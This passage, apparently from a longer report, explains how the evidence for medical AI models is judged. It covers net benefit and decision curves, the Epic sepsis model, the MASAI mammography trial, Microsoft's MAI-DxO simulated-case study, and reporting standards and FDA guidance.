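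The test becomes harder to interpret once doctors act on predictions. If a warning leads a doctor to prevent a kidney injury, the patient's record will make the warning look like a false alarm. Lee and colleagues point out that models trained on past records do not account for these changes in doctors' behaviour.

Local validation also comes late, because a hospital needs evidence from elsewhere to choose which models to test. One hospital's results also cannot support a published claim that a design is better in general. The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* recommends both external validation and local testing before clinical use, since they serve different purposes. It found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%. A hospital may be able to correct this by resetting the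 decision threshold on its own patients.

In *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) object to the word "validated" because no number of successful tests can show that a model will always perform well. Patient populations and the ways of measuring inputs and outcomes differ between places and change over time, so performance will vary. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to develop fewer new models and to run more and better validation studies of the promising ones, with attention to how much performance varies and why.

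A hospital can decide to use a model without a permanent verdict on it. It can adopt the model for a stated group of patients, based on tests in similar places, and set a date for checking it again. Without this option, a regulator or hospital manager might object that somebody has to decide at some point, and that a standard nobody can ever meet does not help.

If performance varies from place to place, so does one model's lead over another, and whether a model is "better at other hospitals" (claim 4) has no single answer. A team can report how many hospitals its model led at, by how much, and where it lost. That takes data from several hospitals but little extra computing, because the models are already trained and only need to make predictions. In the kidney study, such a report would have shown the convolutional network winning at all three horizons in Ilsan and at none in Chuncheon.

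## Does a better score make a model better for patients?

A model can outscore its rivals at every hospital that tests it and still not help patients. Doctors may already suspect what it predicts, or the prediction may arrive too late to change the treatment. Claim 5, that using the model improves care, is about the difference between what happens to patients when a hospital uses the model and what would have happened without it. A score on stored records cannot measure that difference, because those patients received their care before the model made its predictions.

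### What superiority means in a trial

In a superiority trial, researchers try to show that one treatment, test or way of working gives better results than another. Before enrolling patients, they name the comparator (usually current practice), the patients who can take part, and one primary outcome, such as death within 30 days. They also choose the smallest difference that would matter and calculate how many patients they need to detect it. A computer then assigns patients to the groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance and in the care they get.

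Suppose 10% of patients with a certain infection die within 30 days, and doctors agree that a warning tool would be worth adopting if it lowered this to 8%. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group, or 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02², to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. If a drop of one percentage point would be worthwhile, each group needs about 13,500 patients.

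A table of AUROCs has a different entry, or none, in each of these places:

| | Superiority trial | Table of AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Current practice | Other models that the team trained |
| Population | Everyone who meets the entry rules on arrival | Past patients with usable records |
| Outcome | Something that happens to patients | Agreement with a label |
| Smallest difference that matters | Fixed in advance | None, so any lead wins |

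No clinician can say whether a lead of 0.01 in AUROC is large enough to matter, because its value depends on what doctors would do with the predictions.

A new option doesn't always have to be better. A program that saves radiologists hours of work is attractive even if it finds the same cancers they do. Researchers evaluate such options with a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new option is at most slightly worse than the old one. They decide in advance the largest loss they would accept in return for the other advantages, called the margin. The new option passes if the confidence interval rules out any larger loss. This is one half of the equivalence test that Asare and colleagues applied to endoscopy models.

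Passing does not make the new option superior. That would take a confidence interval that lies entirely on the favourable side of no difference.

### Net benefit

Before paying for a trial, a team can check whether a model's predictions would be worth acting on at all. One way is to calculate net benefit, as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of ill patients the model flags, FP is the number of healthy patients it flags, n is the total number of patients, and p is the decision threshold. The last factor, p/(1 − p), is the weight of a false alarm. At a 10% threshold it is 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, because the doctor accepts nine false alarms for each true one.

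Take 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and a threshold of 10%:

| | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged, of 100 | 85 | 80 | 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged, of 900 | 300 | 200 | 900 |
| Net benefit | 0.085 − 0.300/9 = 0.052 | 0.080 − 0.200/9 = 0.058 | 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0 |

Both models have a net benefit above 0, the value for flagging nobody, so both are better than no model, and model B is the more useful of the two. Model A finds five more ill patients than B but raises 100 more false alarms. That is 20 false alarms for each extra patient found, and the doctor would accept only nine. B's net benefit is higher by 0.006, which is equivalent to finding six more ill patients per 1,000 patients assessed with no additional false alarms.

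Model A could still have the higher AUROC. The AUROC depends on how well a model ranks patients across the whole range of risk, including at thresholds no doctor would use, and A may be better there. A doctor with a much lower threshold might also prefer A. At 4%, for example, a doctor accepts up to 24 false alarms for each ill patient found. But both models would flag more people at that threshold, so the team would have to count again.

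### Decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the decision curve in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). It plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each model, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. A doctor can find the threshold that suits the disease and see which line is highest there. This improves on the AUROC because the comparison takes the doctor's view of harm into account.

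However, the net benefit curve uses the same predictions on the same test patients as the AUROC, so any weakness in that test set affects both. Data leakage and shortcuts, for example, raise both. In the thyroid study, the net benefit plot and the AUROCs came from the same 131 patients, so they are not independent evidence for the hybrid network.

Chance affects the curve too. Models A and B must disagree on at least 105 patients, because their totals differ by five ill patients and 100 healthy ones. If they disagree on no others, the gap in net benefit has a standard error of about 0.0025, and the lead of 0.006 looks fairly solid. If they also disagree on another 50 patients, ten of them ill, the standard error grows to about 0.004, and chance could easily explain the lead. Few papers show this uncertainty on their curves.

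The reference lines are also easy to beat. Doctors seldom treat everyone or nobody. Suppose doctors working without a model would have flagged 82 of the 100 ill patients and 190 of the healthy ones. Their net benefit would be 0.061, higher than either model's. When the records include the doctors' own decisions, a team can add the net benefit of those decisions to the plot as a point.

### From the prediction to the treatment

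Net benefit also assumes that a patient at the 10% threshold has a 10% risk, which requires the model to be calibrated at the hospital that uses it. Suppose a hospital where 2% of patients are ill installs model B, which still flags 80% of the ill and 22% of the healthy. Among 1,000 patients, it finds 16 of the 20 who are ill and raises about 218 false alarms. The net benefit is 0.016 − 0.218/9, or −0.008, so the hospital would do better to flag nobody, even though the model's AUROC could be the same as before. The model's predicted risks suit a place where 10% of patients are ill, so they are too high here, and the hospital has to correct them on its own patients before the 10% threshold is useful.

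A clinician must then weigh the prediction, and people do this less well than one might assume from a table of scores. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment in Lahore in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and access to AI suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the suggestions. These physicians averaged 73.3% on a score of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 23 points.

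The second experiment, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, involved 457 American clinicians who judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points from their unaided level, and Bihorac notes that highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. Predictions without the deliberate bias raised accuracy by only 2.9 points. At those rates, the harm would cancel out the gain if about one prediction in five were misleading. Both experiments used written cases, where clinicians could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, so the effects on a ward may be smaller.

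Finally, a prediction benefits patients only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time and the action helps. Testing a model on old records does not show whether any of this happens.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients usually do better with early antibiotics. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, added a sepsis model to its software. The model recalculates each patient's risk during their hospital stay and can alert staff. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, and many hospitals switched it on.

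*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At a score threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised alerts in 18% of the stays while missing 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, which is about seven false alarms for each true one.

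A doctor might tolerate seven false alarms if checking a patient takes two minutes. A more serious problem is that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert could have helped, and there were nearly 40 alerts for each of them. An AUROC does not distinguish them from patients whom doctors were already treating.

Some of the model's apparent skill came from doctors' own judgement. The original version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise a patient's risk score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, counted only predictions made before there were signs that doctors had recognised the illness. The AUROC fell to about 0.5, or chance level.

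Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the news site STAT, the company began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts, and reduced the weight of antibiotic orders.

The original model's poor scores did not rule out a benefit either. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital. For 285 patients, the model's alert appeared in the record and notified a pharmacist, while 313 others received standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days under standard care. Both differences were statistically significant.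 This was one fairly small trial, and it cannot separate the model's effect from that of the pharmacist, who might have speeded up treatment with a cruder alarm. Even so, a hospital choosing between sepsis alerts would learn more from this trial than from another comparison of AUROCs.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is a full-scale test of claim 5. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women whom researchers randomly assigned, between April 2021 and December 2022, to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores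 up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years if it was the woman's last. The researchers tested for non-inferiority with a margin of 20%, so they were prepared to accept up to about one additional interval cancer per 2,800 women, because the program saves work. It cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

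There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12% lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the non-inferiority test. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41).

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, so those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. A difference of 11 between counts of that size could easily be due to chance. If the true reduction is 12%, a superiority trial would need about 590,000 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, eleven times as many as MASAI had. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive tumours (75 against 89) and fewer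 larger ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive and did not test them.

The trial did find a significant difference in sensitivity, a secondary outcome. Of the cancers found at a screening or before the next one, radiologists using AI caught 80.5% at the screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come with more false alarms.

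Sensitivity can rise because screening catches cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next round, or because it finds cancers that would not have appeared by then. These are not equally good for patients. The published figures imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some would have shown up at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused trouble. The expert panel thinks the extra detection is mostly a real benefit, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round would be a better test, because if AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of them should turn up in that round among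 the women screened with AI.

The trial therefore gives good but limited support to claim 5. Swedish radiologists using this program did much less reading, found more cancers at screening, and missed no more, within the trial's margin. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer. It also compared AI with standard practice rather than with other AI, so it provides no evidence about claim 3, whether one training method beats another.

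A better-scoring version of the same program might not improve on this result. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in the trial, with the newer 2.1 on past examinations from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. Under the Swedish reading rules, upgrading would have sent more of the cancers that radiologists already find to a second reader, but no more of the interval cancers.

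The same paper notes that four systems tested on Norwegian data had AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.928. It suggests that accuracy may have plateaued, and that the remaining problem is how best to combine the systems with radiologists. Comparing more AUROCs would not help much with that problem.

### Simulated patients

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, outperformed doctors by a much larger margin than Transpara did, but on simulated cases. Microsoft's researchers published the study in *Science* on October 22, 2026. MAI-DxO has to ask for a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and images, whereas most medical AI receives them all at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) points out.

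In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The system or the physician then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case answers the questions and makes up plausible results for tests the original article did not mention. Physicians reviewed 508 of these answers, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. A second language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the treatment would be largely the same.

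MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that have one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and the last checks the others' work for consistency.

In the *Science* version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The 14 points that physicians gained from reference material show that the size of MAI-DxO's lead depends on the comparator. The study compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, whereas a hospital would call in specialists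 for one of the journal's cases.

The evidence for claim 1, about the score on these cases, is very strong. A gap of 47 points on 304 cases cannot be due to chance in which cases were chosen. Claim 2, about new cases of the same kind, is also well supported. The researchers kept the 56 most recent cases out of development, partly because many of them appeared after the language models had finished training, so the models could not have memorised those answers. Nori, Daswani and colleagues report on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, that the published scores combine validation and test cases. This could make the scores slightly too high, but not by anything close to 47 points.

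Claim 3, that the five-doctor method is better, has weaker support. In the 2025 version, the language model o3 scored 78.6% on its own with tests worth $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO, it scored 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. So most of the lead over physicians came from o3, and MAI-DxO mainly helped by ordering fewer expensive tests. MAI-DxO raised other models' scores more, by 11 points on average.

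The simulation does not support claim 5. The journal chose its cases because they were instructive, and each ends with a definite diagnosis, so they cannot show how often the system would send a healthy person for a needless biopsy. The simulated patients reply in clear clinical language, while real patients forget things and describe their symptoms vaguely. Nobody receives treatment, so there are no patient outcomes to compare.

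Simulation is still useful because researchers can compare many systems on hard cases without putting anyone at risk, and scores like these are a strong argument for a trial. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. That would show whether its accuracy extends to real patients. Testing claim 5 would also require randomly assigning some patients to receive care influenced by MAI-DxO.

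### How often trials find a benefit

Most published randomised trials of medical AI report a benefit. Lam and colleagues examined 39 trials and found results that favoured the AI in 76.9% of them, according to *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a review of trials of AI-based health tools. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found positive primary results in 81% of 86 trials.

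These shares are less encouraging than they look because only eight of the 39 trials in the review by Lam and colleagues had a low risk of bias, and more than half took place at a single centre. In four fifths of the trials, small samples limited how far the results apply elsewhere. Only a third reported how patients responded to treatment, so "favoured the AI" often means that the AI group had more findings or faster work.

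Even a positive result on patients' behaviour may not show that their health improved. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, counts as positive a trial in 168 adults with diabetes and depression that tested an adaptive program for choosing which text messages to send. Daily steps rose by 19% with the program and by 3.9% in the control group. Walking more is probably good for these patients, but the trial's primary outcome was steps, not blood sugar or depression.

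The evidence also varies by field. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, it is strongest in breast screening and in colonoscopy, where programs point out possible polyps on live video. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) describe the effects on patients of the decision support that family doctors use as uncertain in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*. Larger trials are becoming available in some areas. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 trials with almost 1.7 million patients in total, found in a search up to April 2026.

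The 77% and 81% shares don't measure the chance that the winner of a single-dataset comparison will help patients, because hospitals rarely run a randomised trial of a model that has not already passed several other tests, and trials that find no benefit are less likely to be published. Han and colleagues found 86 trials published from 2018 to late 2023, whereas Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference alone.

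## What do reporting standards and regulators ask for?

Few medical AI models reach a randomised trial, so journal editors, reviewers and regulators judge most of them from what the developers write. Editors and reviewers can use reporting standards, which are checklists of what authors should disclose in a paper, and risk-of-bias tools, which are lists of questions that help readers judge whether the reported performance is likely to be too high or too low.

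### Which document covers which study

| Document | Kind of study | Claims that such a study can support |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Developing or testing a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome | 1, 2 and 4 |
| PROBAST+AI | The same studies, for readers judging risk of bias | 1, 2 and 4 |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy of an AI-based test | 1, 2 and 4 |
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | 1, 2 and 4 |
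| DECIDE-AI | First use of decision support by clinicians, including safety | Early evidence on 5 |
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials | 5 |

These documents mostly cover one model at a time, so they don't address claim 3, that one training method is better than another. Their focus on single models suits a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular model. But researchers can follow the relevant standard closely in a single-dataset comparison and still draw the wrong conclusion about which architecture is best.

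Most single-dataset comparisons of medical AI models fall under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting checklist. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) present it as a replacement for a 2015 checklist that dealt mainly with regression. They stress that it covers what authors report and does not prescribe how to build or test a model, so a fully reported study can still be weak.

Judging the study itself is the purpose of PROBAST+AI. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, list 34 questions, 16 about how a team developed its model and 18 about how it tested the model. The two documents compare as follows:

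| Point at issue | What authors report under TRIPOD+AI | What readers check with PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test set size | How they arrived at it, and why it is sufficient | Whether it was reasonable |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals for performance | No separate question |
| Rival models | Measures used to compare models, if relevant, and any tuning | No question |
| Data splits | How they divided the data | Whether they avoided leakage, and whether cross-validation repeated every development step |
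| Other hospitals | Number and location of centres, and differences between development and test data | Whether the patients were representative |
| Repeated training runs | No item | No question |
| Limits on conclusions | Limitations, and their effect on uncertainty and generalisability | Whether patients, inputs and outcome match the intended use |

The gap on repeated training probably exists because researchers wrote the original checklists for regression models. Ordinary logistic regression gives the same model every time a team fits it to the same data, so there was no seed variation to report. A team that trains a neural network once can therefore complete the TRIPOD+AI checklist without mentioning that a second run might have changed the ranking.

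PROBAST+AI is stricter about leakage. One of its questions is whether every input would be available when a doctor used the model. A reader who checked this would notice that the chest X-ray fusion model needed the radiologist's report, and that the newborn model used 72-hour averages to make predictions long before the 72 hours had passed.

*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, explains how reviewers turn the answers into a rating. A single "no" or "probably no" puts a group of questions at high risk of bias, and a study is at low risk overall only if all four groups are. The thyroid study in Chongqing would probably get a high-risk rating, because the researchers calculated that they needed at least 335 patients and analysed 131. That rating would mean that its AUROCs may be misleading, but it would not show by how much or in which direction.

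The other standards matter at particular stages. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the 2021 protocol for STARD-AI, explains that a new checklist was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific reporting rules, which made it hard to compare accuracy between studies. The final checklist, published in 2025, extends STARD, an older standard for reporting a test's accuracy with confidence intervals.

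Under the 2020 version of CLAIM, authors should report whether they separated training and test data by image, patient or institution. They should also report how many models they trained, which would at least reveal when they trained only one, though CLAIM doesn't require more.

DECIDE-AI covers the stage between a test on stored records and a trial, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients and researchers watch for errors and misunderstandings. CONSORT-AI adds to the general standard for trial reports by requiring authors to state, for example, which version of the software they tested and how its output contributed to decisions.

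### What the FDA expects

In the United States, companies usually get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. An AI device can qualify by comparison with a device that uses no AI, as long as the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. For riskier devices, the company must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Neither route requires proof that the device is better than its rivals, so FDA clearance is not evidence of clinical superiority.

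The FDA describes the evidence it would like to see in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a January 2025 draft that it marks as non-binding and not for implementation. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on October 1, 2026 the agency made finalising the draft one of its top priorities for the following 12 months. It was still a draft in early December.

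The FDA's draft guidance asks for much more than a typical results table provides. It says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and that the company should keep the test data away from the developers. It also warns that if the same confounders are present in both sets, correct predictions that rest on a spurious link may be hard to detect. The pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital are an example of this problem.

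The FDA generally advises against relying on a single site and gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be enough. It also recommends that companies testing on foreign patients explain how those patients and their care compare with patients and care in the US. The training and test patients in the Chongqing study all came from one Chinese hospital, so the study would not meet these recommendations.

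Three sites may be enough to show that a model works outside the hospital where its developers trained it, but not to establish which of two similar models is better across hospitals. If model A's lead over model B varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example, the average lead over three hospitals has a standard error of about 0.017, so a true lead of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

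The draft's statistical advice addresses several faults of single-dataset comparisons. Companies should fix the analysis plan and success criteria before the test, justify the sample size, and allow for multiple comparisons. Conclusions based on a score without its uncertainty are generally not acceptable in the main analysis. If a patient contributes several images, the confidence interval has to account for this.

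The FDA also expects a comparator tested on the same patients. It can be a clinician, the standard of care, or another device adequately validated for the same use. A baseline network that the team trained only for the comparison does not qualify. For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which the same kind of doctor reads images with and without the software.

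One of the FDA's examples compares two skin disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. App A has a stricter filter for poor photographs, so it rejects more of the difficult cases and appears more accurate. Suppose A rejects 100 of 500 photographs and classifies 380 of the other 400 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. App B rejects 20 and classifies 432 of the other 480 correctly, or 90%. The FDA suggests a worst-case check that counts every rejected photograph as an error. This lowers A's accuracy to 76% and B's to 86%, so B now ranks higher. The same check would be worth running on the thyroid data, because the researchers excluded some patients whose films were unclear.

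The draft uses "repeatability" to mean how much the output changes when the same operator measures the same patient again with the same device. It does not recommend retraining the model with other seeds, and the FDA doesn't need this for its purpose because the company sells one fixed set of weights. The agency does want to know which version the company tested and how it differs from the released one.

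The FDA also does not expect every company to run a randomised trial. Laboratory tests, accuracy studies, reader studies or studies of patient outcomes may be enough, depending on the device. A hospital can therefore buy an authorised product without anyone having tested whether using it improves care (claim 5).

Under the European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation that covers the device's clinical benefits and considers the alternatives available to patients. For a diagnostic program, the natural alternative is how doctors make the diagnosis now, so a comparison with other AI models would contribute little to the evaluation.

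### Do authors comply?

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, a 2020 *BMJ* review by Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, is a well-known early audit. It covered 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. The reviewers rated 58 of the studies at high risk of bias. In 61, the authors claimed that the AI performed at least as well as the clinicians, and only 31 of the 81 called for further prospective studies or trials. At least 38 studies therefore made the claim and were at high risk of bias, and at least 30 made it without calling for either prospective studies or trials.

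Those studies at least compared models with clinicians. Papers that only rank networks against each other are further from patient care, and the review of 347 conference papers found that they rarely test whether the top network's lead is statistically significant.

Later reviews found similar problems. In 2024, nine years after publishing the first TRIPOD checklist, Collins and colleagues still described prediction studies as often poorly conducted and missing key details. In 2025, Moons and colleagues reported that their own reviews had consistently found most AI prediction studies to be poorly reported and at high risk of bias. The reasons included small samples, poor handling of missing data and failure to deal with overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks in its training data.

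*Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a review from November 2026, applied PROBAST+AI. Of the seven studies in its ratings table, five were at high risk of bias and two were unclear. The most common problem was the choice of participants, rated high risk in five studies, followed by the analysis, in four. ChatGPT helped with the first round of ratings, but the reviewers checked them all and made the final decisions. Seven studies on one topic, using social media posts instead of hospital data, are not enough to estimate how common a high risk of bias is in medical AI as a whole.

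*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a January 2026 review of models that predict a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, used the older version of PROBAST instead of a full PROBAST+AI assessment. Many of the studies predated the new tool and did not describe how the researchers had prevented leakage, tuned the models, checked calibration or chosen thresholds. The PROBAST+AI ratings would mostly have measured missing information, because a reader cannot tell whether a study has leakage if the paper doesn't describe how the data were split.

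It is too early to tell whether TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI have improved practice, because many of the studies in such reviews predate them. The record of the 2015 TRIPOD checklist suggests that publishing a standard achieves little by itself. Collins and colleagues want journals to enforce TRIPOD+AI at submission and funders to require it in grant applications.

### Is this too much for a small team?

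A small team could object that it can't do all this. The Chongqing hospital took about seven months to collect usable data from 131 patients. If two models disagreed as often as in the earlier worked example, supporting a gain of 0.01 in accuracy would take about 2,650 patients, or nearly 12 years of collection at that rate. The team would also need other hospitals with the same cameras and injection technique, and then a trial. If journals required all of it, much of the early research on rare diseases and new kinds of data would go unpublished, and large companies would do most of what remained.

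The objection is fair for claims 4 and 5 and for tiny gaps between similar models, but it is much weaker for the rest. Splitting the data by patient, reporting confidence intervals, adding a logistic regression and describing the tuning take a few days. Even repeated training is feasible for many small datasets.

TRIPOD+AI sets no minimum sample size. Authors have to show that their sample was large enough for their own research question, so a narrower claim can need less evidence. A team can report, without adding patients, that its network scored highest on 131 patients at one hospital and that the lead over the runner-up may be chance.

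The claim that takes fewer patients to support is sometimes also the more useful one. In the thyroid study, the hybrid network made seven errors in predicting second-echelon spread, while a simple rule based on cancer in the sentinel node made 27. Even if the two never erred on the same patient, the difference of 20 is about 3.4 standard deviations, so the choice of patients is unlikely to explain it. With a gap this large, about 30 patients would be enough to reduce the chance of a reversed order to 5%, compared with 2,650 patients for a gap of 0.01. Even allowing for some luck in the best of nine scores, the study gives far stronger evidence that the hybrid beats the rule than that it beats the plain Transformer.

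A weakness of the reply is that narrow claims tend to broaden. Zhou and colleagues were cautious in their discussion, but their plain-language summary promised that the tool would help doctors. Small teams can also use a model at their own hospital without publishing any claim, and patients there then bear the risk of an error.

According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026), Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. These models would still be regulated, but not like commercial devices. Three experts interviewed by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, supported the plan. Lighter rules on outside data would make sense because a hospital's claim about its own patients is narrower than a company's claim about patients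 everywhere. The hospital would still need a sound test on its own patients before doctors acted on the predictions.
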